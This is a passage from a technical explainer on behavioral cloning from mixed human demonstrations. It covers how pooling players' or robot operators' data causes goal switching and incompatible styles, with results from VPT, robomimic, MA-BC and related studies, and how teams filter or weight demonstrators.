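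Mandlekar and colleagues count these recombinations as new skills, and they are useful if someone later selects the outcome. The team trained a second policy on the first one's runs, adding an image of the desired final scene as input. This second policy moved bread from the table to the plate in 80% of attempts and from the container to the oven in 50%. A policy given the same kind of image but trained only on the original demonstrations never succeeded at either task. Recombination is a fault when the robot is supposed to finish what the person at the start of the recording was doing.

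Plain cloning can switch goals even more reliably. In a simulated version, every scripted demonstration ran through a narrow gap in the middle, either from the top left to the bottom right or from the top right to the bottom left. The cloned policy always reached a goal, but always the one on the side where it had started. It probably averaged the two directions at the gap and came out slightly on its starting side, where demonstrators from the other group were heading for their own goal.

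### Three players and three projects

In these cases each demonstrator had a clear goal, and the policy mixed those goals. Pooling demonstrations can also produce an agent that makes the most popular choice every time but whose choices no goal explains. Suppose three players share a Minecraft world with sites for a house, a farm and a mine, and rank the projects as follows.

| Player | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
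|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | House | Farm | Mine |
| Ben | Farm | Mine | House |
| Cleo | Mine | House | Farm |

When two projects are available, each player works on the one they rank higher. Ana and Cleo prefer the house to the farm, Ana and Ben prefer the farm to the mine, and Ben and Cleo prefer the mine to the house. A memoryless policy trained on equal amounts of their play makes each of these majority choices with probability two thirds, and always makes them at temperature 0. No single ranking explains these choices, because the house would have to rank above the farm, the farm above the mine, and the mine above the house. Voting theorists call this Condorcet's paradox.

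The cycle can stop the policy from finishing anything. Suppose the route for fetching the farm's materials passes the house, the route from the house passes the mine, and the route from the mine passes the farm. At temperature 0, the policy switches to each project it passes and circles through all three indefinitely. Ana, Ben and Cleo each change projects at most twice before they reach their favorite and stay there. At temperature 1, the policy switches with probability two thirds on each trip, so it finishes a project that needs ten trips only about once in 59,000 attempts.

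### Would sampling one player help?

The policy can break the cycle within a session by drawing one player at the start and acting as that player throughout. A policy with full memory gets the same result without an explicit draw. If it leaves the farm for the house, it can't be imitating Ben. If it then leaves the house for the mine, it can't be imitating Ana either. Only Cleo is left, and Cleo stays at the mine, so here the policy stops cycling even at temperature 0.

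The reply is weaker when a project outlasts a session. Ana returns to her house the next day, but the policy may draw Ben and start on the farm. Over many sessions, it still chooses the house over the farm, the farm over the mine, and the mine over the house, each two thirds of the time. The policy has a goal in each session, but as a whole it has no ranking of the three projects. To fix that, someone would have to keep the same player across sessions or choose a project for the policy.

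Even if a policy imitates one person for a whole session, it can do worse than a compromise between the demonstrators' goals. Suppose one driver cares only about speed and scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, while another scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety. A policy that picks one of them at random with equal probability for each trip averages 5 on both. If a moderate driver could score 7 on both, the policy would do better on both objectives by driving moderately.

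### When merging experts is worse on every objective

*Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for experts who make different trade-offs among the same objectives. It assumes that each expert is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. It proves that a single policy cloned from the merged data may not be Pareto-optimal, even with unlimited data. In one constructed case, another policy beats the cloned policy on every objective by at least a third of the highest possible score.

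"Worse on every objective" means worse than some other possible policy, not worse than every expert. If the state is fully visible and the drivers recorded equally many trips, the occupancy theorem applies to speed and safety separately, so the per-step mixture averages 5 on each, as the driver-per-trip policy does. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues point out that weighting the experts equally in every state, regardless of how often each visited it, can do worse still.

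How serious this is depends on what the policy is for. With one driver per trip, every trip is the best possible by somebody's standards, and a policy meant to imitate the whole group of drivers should produce both kinds of trip. But the moderate driver is better for a taxi company that wants its whole fleet to be reasonably fast and reasonably safe.

One remedy is to train a separate policy for each expert, but that wastes data because the experts agree in many situations. The speed-loving driver and the safety-loving driver both stop for a closed gate. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues' algorithm, MA-BC, shares only the data on which the experts agree:

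1. Find every state that appears in at least two experts' recordings and in which two experts acted differently.
2. Remove those states from the merged data. What remains is the common data.
3. Train one policy per expert on that expert's own recordings plus the common data.

Each expert's own recordings then have to cover only the states where the experts disagree, and the merged recordings can cover the rest. This requires much less data if the experts visit many of the same states. If they don't, one expert's recordings contain little information about the situations another expert faces, and the paper proves that no method of this kind can overcome this limitation.

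In three small simulated tasks, the merged clone never approached the Pareto-optimal policies, however much data it had. Separate policies did approach them, and MA-BC's policies did so with fewer recordings. The team also tested MA-BC on a simulated drone, with one fast expert and one that saved energy. Exact states almost never repeat in continuous flight, so the team shared data from states that were close together. This helped when recordings were scarce, but with more data, sharing too freely brought in the other expert's habits and made the policy worse.

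These experts were programs, each optimal for its own trade-offs. Human demonstrations don't satisfy that assumption of optimality, because people's actions can also differ when one of them makes a mistake. MA-BC would treat a novice's mistake as a difference in goals and preserve it in the novice's policy.

### Does goal mixture explain VPT's poor crafting?

Mixed goals initially seem to explain why VPT made so few crafting tables. Baker and colleagues report that it averaged 0.19 per hour of play, while their contractors averaged 5.44. A proficient player needs about 50 seconds to make one, so an hour allows about 70 attempts. VPT must have seldom tried, or abandoned or failed at nearly all of its attempts.

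Mixed goals could explain why the policy crafts so little, if it gathers wood like someone about to craft and then wanders off like someone exploring. But many of the web players were beginners, who may also craft little. A crafting table takes about 970 consecutive actions, so small imitation errors could spoil many attempts. The web videos may also look different from the test game. The crafting rate in those videos would be a fairer standard than the contractors' rate, because the policy imitates the web players.

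Two rounds of further cloning help distinguish between these explanations. The team first continued training on web videos with descriptions such as "let's play episode 1", which show the start of a game. These videos were already part of the policy's training data, so the change narrowed the range of activities without adding a new kind of footage. The policy then made 2.5 times as many tables, or about one every two hours, but this closed little of the gap.

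The second round used 420 hours of demonstrations by contractors building houses. The policy then made 213 times as many tables, and it made wooden and stone tools for the first time. The training took only about six hours on 16 graphics processors, so the original policy had probably learned much of the skill already. But the new data changed the goal, the players, the look of the game and the accuracy of the action labels together.

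Baker and colleagues suggest that the larger VPT policies had focused too much on visual peculiarities of the web videos, and that a little extra training on contractor footage corrected this. Of the three policies they compared, the smallest crafted best before the extra training and the largest crafted best after it. All three also quickly became better at predicting contractor recordings left out of that training.

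A 213-fold increase amounts to about 40 crafting tables an hour, which is seven times the contractors' rate and presumably far more than a house needs. The house recordings lasted at most 20 minutes, but the test ran for an hour, so the policy may have kept repeating the start of the task. A high crafting rate therefore doesn't prove that the policy was pursuing a coherent purpose.

### A game with three destinations

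*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao et al., 2024) studies a case with three possible goals. In the team game *Bleeding Edge*, players start on an island and run for about ten seconds to one of three jump pads, which launch them to different parts of the map. The policy, cloned from 9,875 hours of play, has a memory of about three seconds, less than a third of the time needed to reach a pad.

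The policy reached a pad in 56% of 1,000 runs, and it used all three pads but favored the middle one. The team then continued training on 300 successful runs, 100 to each pad, and the success rate rose to 89%. Switching between pads can't have caused most of the original failures, because the policy still had three destinations and three seconds of memory after the extra training. It can probably infer which pad it was heading for from the direction the character is running.

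Jelley and colleagues mainly blame differences between the recordings and the test. For example, the recordings included 13 characters but the test used only one, and the policy began each test without the footage that normally precedes a run. The 300 runs also left out players who weren't heading for a pad, so a broader mixture of goals may have contributed.

The team next trained the policy to go to one chosen pad. They trained a second network to score runs, using comparisons that favored that pad, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the policy's score. This worked for the left pad after about a day of play. For the right pad, success stalled at around 40%, because only 1% of the policy's earlier runs to that pad had started on the right-hand side of the island. From there, the policy almost never went to the right pad, so reinforcement learning had little behavior to strengthen.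 Extra cloning on the highest-scoring fifth of the policy's own runs solved the problem. Choosing a goal afterward thus works best if the behavior prior already pursues that goal from every starting point.

### Giving the policy an intention

Instead of removing the other goals, as Jelley and colleagues did, one can keep them all and give the policy an extra input, called a latent intention, that selects one. This doesn't require labeled recordings. *IntentionGAN*, by Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues, adds such an input to GAIL, the adversarial imitation method. Alongside the discriminator, another network predicts the intention from the policy's current state and action, and the policy receives extra reward when the prediction is right. This reward encourages the policy to behave in a recognizably different way under each intention.

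The demonstrations for a simulated two-legged walker mixed running forward, running backward and jumping. The policy learned to do each under a different value of the intention. Without the extra reward, the policy jumped regardless of the intention's value. A simulated humanoid learned to balance and run forward but still ran backward poorly. InfoGAIL, which Yunzhu Li, Jiaming Song and Stefano Ermon published in 2017, adds a similar hidden variable to GAIL.

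A latent intention prevents goal switching only if its value stays fixed for the whole run. It also has to correspond to a goal, and training doesn't guarantee that. The network might instead separate players who drag planks from players who use the recipe book, because that difference is also easy to recognize. And the network can't infer the intention from a single state and action when people with different goals act the same way in that state.

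Petitbois and colleagues use a simpler method. They give each recording its own short list of numbers and train these lists together with the policy. At the start of each run, they pick one recording's list at random and use it until the end, so the policy is a whole-trajectory mixture by design.

One test used a maze where a left-hand and a right-hand route meet in the middle and separate again. Half the distance between two distributions of routes is the share of runs that would have to change route for the distributions to match. That share was 2% for the proposed method and 5% for a policy that uses recent history, but 32% for one that predicts several actions at a time. All three policies reached the exit in at least 99% of runs. The measure also counts an imbalance between the two real routes, so some of the 32% may come from that rather than from runs that switched routes in the middle.

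The drawback is that a recording shows what worked in one set of circumstances. With recordings of 12 routes through the same maze, the method succeeded every time from the usual starting point but only 45% of the time when the start varied slightly. Success rose to 68% when the policy also learned from the actions in similar recordings while using one recording's numbers. In most of the other tasks, however, this change made the policy's mix of behaviors less like the demonstrators'.

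### Committing to several actions at once

In action chunking, a policy predicts a sequence of actions and carries it out before planning again. *Bidirectional Decoding* (Liu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) analyzes why this sometimes helps. A demonstrator's subgoal or preferred hand persists from step to step, but a policy with little memory can't observe it. Within a chunk, the policy takes account of the earlier actions when predicting each later one, so it can follow one subgoal throughout the chunk.

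Executing actions in chunks makes the policy slower to react, because it doesn't use new observations until the chunk ends. Liu and colleagues prove that longer chunks do better when the world is predictable and the demonstrators' past strategies were varied, and worse when surprises are common and old information matters little. Their method replans at every step. It samples many possible chunks and favors those that continue the previous plan and those that resemble the output of a well-trained policy more than a weak one's. They report a relative improvement of over 32% for recent robot policies.

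However, a chunk of 50 actions lasts only two and a half seconds at VPT's 20 actions per second. That can stop a robot from switching hands or sides halfway through a grasp, but it can't keep a player working on the same house for ten minutes. Even for short tasks, experiments by Lazzati and colleagues suggest that chunking often helps for reasons other than commitment.

### Telling the policy its goal

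Goal conditioning gives the policy a description of the goal at every step, so the policy doesn't have to remember it. Baker and colleagues trained a VPT policy this way, using what players said in their videos as the goal description. The sentence "I'm going to chop wood" made the policy collect more wood, but "I'm going to make a house" had no visible effect. When the policy was told to make a wooden pickaxe but had the materials for a stone one, it often made the stone one anyway, as most players would.

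In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) took the goals from the recordings. They chose a later moment in a recording, converted the 16 frames ending there into a list of numbers, and trained VPT to predict the player's actions up to that moment with those numbers as an extra input. This technique, called hindsight relabeling, needs no written labels. A second network converts text into the same kind of numbers, so a user can type an instruction.

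The policy still often ignored its goal and did what players usually do. To correct this, Lifshitz and colleagues compare its predictions with and without the goal and exaggerate the difference. Each action's new probability is proportional to

p(a | goal)^(1+λ) / p(a)^λ

where λ sets the strength. Suppose a player digs 10% of the time in general and 20% of the time when the goal is a hole. With λ = 4, the policy digs 86% of the time. With this correction, STEVE-1 completed 12 of 13 early-game tasks.

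These are mostly short tasks, such as chopping down a tree. For building and crafting, the team gave the policy a series of instructions, which helped a great deal. Whoever writes the series then makes the steps fit together as a whole. Hindsight relabeling also doesn't separate what players wanted from what happened to them. If a player falls into a cave, the preceding steps are labeled as if the cave had been the goal. GROOT, another Minecraft policy, takes a video clip as its instruction instead of text, so a user can demonstrate a goal that is hard to put into words.

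Longer goals need labels at several levels. In *AceAction-5M*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) labeled about 5,000 hours of play from 42 games with overall tasks, subgoals and individual actions. In one example, the player must approach a building, scout the entrance, fight the enemy and fall back to cover. A policy might fight well and still fail because it chases an opponent when it should retreat. The labels therefore mark where each subgoal begins and ends. A new segment starts when the player's main objective or target changes, regardless of how long the previous segment lasted.

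A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, wrote these labels from the video and the recorded actions. The labels passed 95.8% of human reviewers' checks on a sample of 500 recordings, but the reviewers could judge only whether the labels fit what was on the screen. The labeling process builds each overall task by joining neighboring subgoals. If a player gave up on one project and began another, the joined label could present both as a single task, and a policy trained on it would learn to treat the switch as part of the instructed task.

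## When pooling operators hurts a robot policy

A robot policy trained on two people's demonstrations may do worse than one trained on either person's alone, even when both people have the same goal. For example, both may be trying to place a nut on a rod, but one moves the robot arm across the table and then down, while the other moves it down and then across.

Two demonstrators are compatible if each one's demonstrations are as useful in a shared training set as in a set of their own. *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2022) uses a weaker standard, under which new demonstrations are compatible if they don't make the existing policy worse. Demonstrations can meet this standard and fail the first one if, for example, 40 of them help only as much as 20 would in a set of their own. In the experiments below, the demonstrators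 all have the same goal and differ only in skill and style.

### Six operators and a square nut

Much of the evidence comes from robomimic, a collection of robot demonstrations. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced it along with a comparison of learning methods. Six operators, who steered a robot arm remotely, each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. Two were experienced (the "Better" group), two adequate ("Okay") and two inexperienced ("Worse"). For comparison, one experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations alone.

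In the simulated Square task, the robot has to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod within 25 seconds. The table gives success rates for plain behavioral cloning, which has no memory, and BC-RNN, which uses a recurrent network to carry information from one step to the next.

| Training data | Demonstrations | Without memory | BC-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Worse operators | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
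| Two Better operators | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Worse and Better together | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| All six operators | 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| One experienced operator | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% |

Adding 100 Worse demonstrations to 100 Better ones lowered the success rate by 12 percentage points for a policy without memory and raised it by 7 for one with memory. Memory also helped more when the data came from several people, adding 25 points on the six operators' data but only 5 on the single operator's. One would expect this if the policy uses its memory to infer who is acting.

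However, memory can also help a policy carry out a plan. In the harder Transport task, where two robot arms pass a hammer between them, memory added 54 points whether the policy trained on one operator's data or six operators' data. Being able to represent several ways of acting also mattered. When Mandlekar and colleagues replaced BC-RNN's mixture of bell curves with a single predicted action, its success on the six operators' data dropped, and on Transport it dropped by more than half.

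The single operator's 200 demonstrations produced a better policy than the six operators' 300. But that operator was more skilled than most of the six, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in performance comes from mixing operators and how much from lower skill.

### Measuring what a demonstration is worth

*The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a quantity called the data multiple. If a policy needs N demonstrations from the Better operators to reach some success rate, and kN from the Worse operators to reach the same rate, the data multiple of the Worse set is k.

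To estimate it on Square, they trained 768 BC-RNN policies on sets of 12 to 100 demonstrations, with the Worse operators supplying none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of each set. They plotted each policy's log-odds of success, log(successes/failures), against the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, and fitted parallel lines to the different mixtures. If the all-Worse line lies a distance d to the right of the all-Better line, matching the Better set's success rate takes e^d times as many Worse demonstrations. The average distance was 0.44, so the multiple is e^0.44, or 1.55. Matching 40 Better demonstrations therefore takes about 62 Worse ones, and each Worse demonstration is worth 1/1.55 = 0.65 of a Better one.

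This gives a test of compatibility in the stricter sense. If every demonstration kept the value it has in its own group's set, a set in which a share p of the demonstrations is Worse would have the multiple k_add, where

1/k_add = (1 − p) + p/1.55

For a half-and-half set, the right-hand side is 0.82 and k_add is 1.22. Matching 40 Better demonstrations should therefore take 49 mixed ones, but it takes about 55. That is 13% more than predicted from the separate values, with a 95% interval from 6% to 21%.

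### Slow policies and failing policies

Much of the difference between the two groups on Square was speed. Worse demonstrations lasted 1.93 times as long as Better ones on average, and 13 of the 100 Worse demonstrations ran past the 25-second limit. The policies learned the pace of their demonstrations. When they placed the nut without dropping or regrasping it, policies trained on the Worse operators took 1.95 times as long from grasp to success as those trained on the Better operators.

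Guo and colleagues let every test run continue for up to 200 seconds and recorded when it first succeeded, so they could score the same policies under different time limits. With 100 seconds instead of 25, the all-Worse multiple falls from 1.55 to 1.11. At 100 demonstrations, the longer limit raises the success rate of the all-Worse policies from 35% to 52%, but that of the all-Better policies only from 55% to 57%. (These rates are lower than robomimic's partly because robomimic reports the best policy found during training, while Guo and colleagues test the final one.) The Worse operators' low score in the earlier table is therefore partly due to the time limit. But slowness isn't always the main problem, since on robomimic's Can task, where the robot moves a can from one bin to another, the multiple falls only from 1.88 to 1.61.

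Allowing more time doesn't reduce the harm from mixing. At every limit from 20 to 200 seconds, the half-and-half set on Square needs 13% to 14% more demonstrations than predicted. With 100 demonstrations and a 100-second limit, replacing half of the inexperienced (Worse) operators' demonstrations with experienced operators' demonstrations lowered the success rate from 52% to 47%. Weighting the two groups differently can't explain this drop, because any weighted average of their separate values is at least as high as the Worse group's value. With 24 demonstrations, the half-and-half and all-Worse policies did equally well.

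The extra weight that slow operators get in training is not the main reason the mixed set needs more demonstrations than predicted. With robomimic's usual sampling, the Worse operators supply 66% of the training sequences in a half-and-half set. Guo and colleagues trained 288 policies with this sampling and another 288 with sampling that draws every demonstration equally often. The mixed set needed 15% more demonstrations than predicted with the usual sampling and 14% more with equal sampling.

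### Adding data helps, but mixing has a cost

In robomimic, BC-RNN improved when the Worse demonstrations were added to the Better ones. This does not necessarily contradict the results above, because adding them also doubled the amount of data. Dividing the size of a training set by its data multiple gives the number of Better demonstrations it is worth, which puts the effects of data quality and quantity on one scale. The table gives this number for Square, using Guo and colleagues' multiples.

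| Training set | Worth at 25 s | Worth at 25 s if values added up | Worth at 100 s | Worth at 100 s if values added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 Better | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 40 Worse | 26 | 26 | 36 | 36 |
| 20 Better and 20 Worse | 29 | 33 | 34 | 38 |
| 40 Better and 40 Worse | 58 | 66 | 67 | 76 |

When the policy has 25 seconds to succeed, adding 40 Worse demonstrations to 40 Better ones helps about as much as adding 18 more Better ones. On their own, those 40 Worse demonstrations would be equivalent to 26 Better ones. They are compatible with the Better ones in the weaker sense, because the policy improves, but not in the stricter sense. Guo and colleagues tested four such additions, ranging from 12 to 40 demonstrations, and each raised the success rate at every time limit they compared.

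A team that already has demonstrations from inexperienced operators should therefore usually keep them. The case for paying for new ones is weaker, because they are less useful and take longer to record. Replacing one hour of Better recording takes about three hours of Worse recording (1.55 × 1.93), so switching to these Worse operators saves money only if they earn less than a third as much per hour.

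The exact figures shouldn't be applied to other robots, because they come from two simulated tasks and four operators, and the policies received the objects' exact positions instead of camera images. On Can, the mixed set needed 9% more demonstrations than predicted, with an interval from 1% to 17%. The estimate for a diffusion policy on Square was similar, but it came from only eight training runs and its interval included zero. The recurrent policies also had very little memory, because the tests cleared it every ten steps, or half a second. That may be enough time to estimate how fast the arm is moving, but it isn't enough to recognize an operator from a whole demonstration.

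### Experienced operators can be incompatible too

Even the all-Better set mixes two people. When Guo and colleagues trained policies on 40 demonstrations from a single Better operator, the odds of success were on average 1.8 times as high as when the 40 demonstrations came from both. They also estimated how useful each operator's demonstrations were alone, and used this to predict how many demonstrations the pooled sets would need. Pooling the two Better operators took about 40% more demonstrations than predicted, pooling the two Worse operators about 21% more, and pooling all four about 51% more. These estimates have wide intervals, but they suggest that most of the harm comes from mixing people, even at the same skill level, and a smaller part from mixing skill levels.

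Gandhi and colleagues found the same pattern with a simpler kind of policy. Trained on 50 Square demonstrations from one experienced operator, it succeeded 38.7% of the time. Adding more demonstrations from the same operator raised the success rate to 54.3%. Adding demonstrations from robomimic's other Better operator instead raised it only to 40.3%, and adding those from each of the two Okay operators lowered it to 37.3% and 27.3%.

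When the starting set is small, adding a few demonstrations can sharply lower a policy's success rate. Gandhi and colleagues trained a robot policy on 25 demonstrations of opening a drawer and putting a hammer inside, and it succeeded 24.7% of the time. Adding five demonstrations from one person raised the success rate to 38.0%, while adding five from another lowered it to 4.0%.

To find out where operators conflict, they score each recorded step by comparing the new person's action a with the action π(s) that the existing policy would take in the same state:

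M = 1 − min( (π(s) − a)² / λ , 1 ) if the state is familiar, and M = 1 otherwise

The threshold λ is the squared difference that counts as complete disagreement. On Square it was 0.4, so a squared difference of 0.1 scores 0.75, and one of 0.4 or more scores 0. To estimate whether a state is familiar, the method trains five networks on the same data and measures how much their predictions differ. If the predictions are similar, the policy has probably already learned what to do there, and demonstrating a different action will interfere with that. If they differ widely, almost any sensible demonstration is useful.

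Gandhi and colleagues then used the score to coach operators. Before recording, each operator watched five runs in the original operator's style. During recording, a green or red light showed whether the current action was compatible. If more than 5% of a demonstration's steps scored zero, the system rejected it and replayed the worst moments next to a compatible example.

One test used a real robot arm that had to slide a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. The original operator always tilted the pan forward, and a policy trained on 15 of these demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time. Four other people then recorded five demonstrations each without coaching, and some tilted the pan sideways. After retraining, average success fell to 30%, and in one failed run the policy moved both sideways and forward. Demonstrations that the same four people recorded after coaching raised average success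 to 85%.

The uncoached demonstrations took 264 steps, against 307 for the original operator's, so these people weren't simply slower. But they always recorded without coaching first, so practice could explain some of the improvement. A study in simulation avoided this problem by randomly assigning 16 people to receive coaching or not, though it found a smaller effect. The starting policy succeeded 13.3% of the time, compared with 9.6% for policies with uncoached demonstrations added and 15.7% for those with coached demonstrations added.

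Coaching treats the first operator's style as the correct one. This does little harm when nobody cares which way the pan tilts, but Gandhi and colleagues point out that it causes problems when people have preferences, such as whether the milk or the cereal goes into the bowl first.

One of their results seems to conflict with robomimic's. With recurrent networks on Square, adding the other three operators' demonstrations cut success from 31% to about 10%, so memory didn't help. But they trained these networks with squared error, which averages conflicting actions. They also tried a network that could represent two ways of acting but had no memory, and it did badly too. BC-RNN has both abilities, which may be why it benefits from mixed data, although none of these experiments isolates that combination.

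### Inconsistent actions

A second operator adds to the training set new situations, which help the policy recover from mistakes, and new responses to old situations, which may conflict with the first operator's. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) separates these effects in simulation by adding random noise to scripted demonstrations. The noise is added either to the demonstrator's actions, which makes the demonstrator inconsistent, or to how the environment responds to them, which pushes the robot into new states while the demonstrator still reacts consistently.

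When noise in the world and noise in the actions were matched to spread the demonstrations over a similar range of states, noise in the world often improved the policy, up to a point. Noise in the actions was much more harmful when demonstrations were few, because the policy couldn't learn the intended action from a handful of noisy examples. With many demonstrations, the random errors largely averaged out. Two operators' habits wouldn't average out in the same way, since the average of a forward tilt and a sideways tilt is a third movement.

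Belkhale and colleagues call the desired property action consistency, meaning that the demonstrators' actions in a given state have low entropy. They also prove a bound on how far a policy's states can drift from the demonstrators'. The bound weights each mismatch between the policy's and the demonstrators' actions by the number of steps remaining, so disagreement about how to approach the nut can do more harm than disagreement about the final push.

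Consistency is hard to measure in human data. On Square, the variance of actions in similar states was 0.062 for the Better operators, 0.099 for the Okay ones and 0.061 for the Worse ones. By this measure the Worse operators were as consistent as the Better ones, yet memoryless policies succeeded 36% of the time when trained on Better data and 2% when trained on Worse data. The team noticed that the Worse operators grasped different parts of the nut instead of its handle. Comparing single steps can miss this, because a small difference in one movement may lead to an entirely different grasp. Demonstration length matched the ranking of the groups better, at 190 steps for Better, 250 for Okay and 350 for Worse.

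### Differences in speed and differences in path

Demonstration length also matters apart from the time limit. Suppose two operators move the arm along the same 10-centimeter path to the nut, one in 10 steps and the other in 20. A policy that predicts the next 10 actions is then trained, for the same starting image, on one sequence that reaches the nut and another that gets only halfway.

In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that such differences in speed are mostly noise, while differences in path can be useful strategies. They added a model that predicts movement speed from the observation and used it to remove speed differences from the training data while keeping the different paths. This improved a large robot policy's performance by 15%, the gain they would expect from 2.5 times as much pre-training data.

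Guo and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Policies trained on a single operator's data had median completion times of 7.6 and 11.2 seconds for the two Better operators, and 18.5 and 18.8 seconds for the two Worse operators. The Better pair differed more in speed, and the estimated harm from pooling their data was also greater. But two pairs are too few to establish the connection, and the operators' paths may have differed as well.

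Differences in path aren't always useful either. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Entropy*, measure them separately from speed. They reduce each approach path to 50 evenly spaced points, then shift, rotate and scale it relative to the target. Two people who follow the same curve at different speeds, or toward targets in different places, therefore get the same description. The geometric entropy of a set of paths is

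H = log(effective number of independent shape variations) + log(total variance)

In the simulated experiments, a motion planner sent the arm through a waypoint on a circle above the target. In a block-stacking task, nearly straight descents had an entropy of 2.90. Entropy rose to 3.67 when the waypoints were scattered around the widest circle, but only to 3.00 when they were all on the same side of that circle, because the detours, though long, were consistent.

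As Luo and colleagues increased the entropy, success usually rose at first and then fell. A little variety kept the policy from depending on one narrow route, but more variety made it unclear which route the policy should follow. The best level of variety was lower for easier tasks and larger datasets. A large pretrained model did best with the least variety. A second operator's routes may therefore help a weak policy and hurt a strong one on the same task.

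### Does enough data solve the problem?

*MimicGen* (Mandlekar, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) reports a result in which operator skill seems unimportant. The MimicGen system turns a few human demonstrations into many. It cuts each one into segments, such as grasping the nut and placing it, and moves each segment to fit new object positions. It then runs the combined movement in simulation and keeps it only if the task succeeds. The team generated 1,000 Square demonstrations from 10 by a Better operator and another 1,000 from 10 by a Worse operator. Policies trained on either set succeeded 90.7% of the time.

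The gap returned when the nut and the rod could start in a much wider range of positions. The policies then succeeded 73.3% of the time with the Better source and 59.3% with the Worse one. Guo and colleagues' data also gives some reason to doubt that the gap closes as datasets grow. Between 12 and 100 demonstrations on Square, the trend implies that the number of Worse demonstrations needed to replace a Better one rises by about 31%, though the interval is 5% to 68%.

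MimicGen's 1,000 demonstrations are variations on ten performances by one person, and the system discards every failed attempt. The policy therefore gets about a hundred examples of each performance in different positions, with no second person's habits to conflict with them. The experiment is good evidence that many consistent examples can make up for an operator's inexperience, but it didn't test whether they can also make up for conflicts between two operators' habits.

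## Choosing and weighting whose demonstrations count

A team that doubts some of its demonstrators can leave their recordings out of training or give them less weight. Suppose it multiplies each of person i's terms in the cloning loss by a factor c_i. The best memoryless policy is then

π(a | s) = Σ c_i N_i(s) π_i(a | s) / Σ c_i N_i(s)

where N_i(s) is still the number of recorded steps that person i spent in state s. Filtering sets c_i to 0 for some people and leaves it at 1 for the rest, while weighting can use any positive value. Either way, the result is still a mixture of whoever remains. If a filter cuts a hundred park walkers down to the best two, one of whom always goes left and the other always right, a memoryless clone still mixes their routes.

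Filtering and weighting differ most in states that few people reach. Suppose a novice and an expert each spent 100 steps in front of a furnace, and only the novice fell into a ravine. Weighting the novice's data by 0.1 cuts the novice's share of the furnace data from 50% to 9%. The novice's share of the ravine data stays at 100%, because the weight cancels when all the data comes from one person. Filtering out the novice, which is the same as using a weight of 0, leaves the policy with no data about the ravine.

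A team can drop all of a demonstrator's data, some of their episodes, or single actions. Dropping a chess player's losses makes the player look stronger than they are. Dropping single actions can teach the policy behavior that nobody demonstrated. If a team deletes every idle step from the earlier furnace-menu example, only the two players' button presses remain, so the policy presses the button immediately, although even the faster player took a full second to press it.

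### Who uploads, and what a search finds

Much of the selection happens before anyone designs a filter. Web videos come only from people who record themselves and publish the videos, and researchers then narrow that group through the phrases they search for. About a third of the 29 search phrases that Baker and colleagues list for VPT are for the start of a new world or the first episode of a series, and none are for late-game projects such as castles.

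The team also rejected videos whose titles or descriptions contained terms such as "multiplayer", "timelapse" or the name of a game console. It wanted footage that matched the test conditions, in which one player uses a mouse and keyboard. But this filter presumably excluded many people who play Minecraft mainly to spend time with others, whose goals may differ from those of someone playing alone.

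NitroGen drew on a narrower group of people because its videos had to show the player's controller on screen. Magne and colleagues say they chose videos to balance games, genres and skill levels. Their breakdown of the data covers games and genres but not skill, so it is unclear how well they balanced skill. The 71,000 hours of raw video average 87 hours per creator, though a few prolific creators could have contributed much more each. Action role-playing games make up 35% of the filtered hours and platform games 18%. Magne and colleagues acknowledge that the data underrepresents games played with a keyboard, so people who mostly play strategy games have little influence on the policy.

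### Filters for clean video and for activity

VPT's main filter kept footage that looked like ordinary survival mode, in which players have to gather or craft everything they use. It worked in three steps:

1. Five online workers sorted 8,800 video frames into clean survival mode, survival mode with something added to the picture, and everything else. They recognized survival mode by the health and hunger bars at the bottom of the screen.
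2. The team used an existing image model to convert each frame into a list of numbers, and trained a classifier on these lists to predict the workers' labels.
3. The classifier checked three frames per second of every video. The team kept videos with at least 80% clean frames and cut out the clean stretches that lasted five seconds or more.

Baker and colleagues filtered the video mainly for simplicity and to save computation. They expected that a large enough model with enough data would also play well if trained on the unfiltered video.

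The filter uses only the picture, but it also affects which players and goals are represented in the data. It removes footage of creative mode, which has no health bar and which many people use for elaborate building. It also removes footage from players who keep their face or a channel logo on the screen. These players may be the more professional video makers, and they may play differently from people who upload plain footage.

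Both teams also filtered out inactivity to keep their policies from idling too much. Baker and colleagues tried deleting every idle step, only runs of three or more, and only runs of 21 or more. Deleting idle steps generally increased crafting, and deleting runs of three or more worked slightly better than the other two options. They discovered this only after training their largest models and couldn't repeat all the experiments.

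Magne and colleagues instead dropped whole segments, keeping only those in which the player pressed a button or moved a joystick in at least half of the time steps. This left 55% of the data. The filter keeps short pauses in busy segments but removes the few actions in quiet ones. A player who stands back to study an enemy's attacks therefore loses more footage than one who charges in, so a side effect is probably that cautious players count for less.

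### Broad training first, narrow training second

A team can also train on demonstrations from the whole crowd first, then on a selected part of them. The two rounds of further cloning that increased VPT's production of crafting tables are an example. For the early-game set, the team took the first five minutes of each video whose description contained a phrase such as "from scratch", which gave about 3,000 hours. The house-building set was much smaller and cost about $8,000 to record. The table shows how many times more of each item the policy collected or crafted after the further cloning than before it.

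| Item | After early-game videos | After contractors' house building |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | 4.3 | 7 |
| Planks | 6.1 | 59 |
| Crafting tables | 2.5 | 213 |
| All crafting | 5.5 | 59 |

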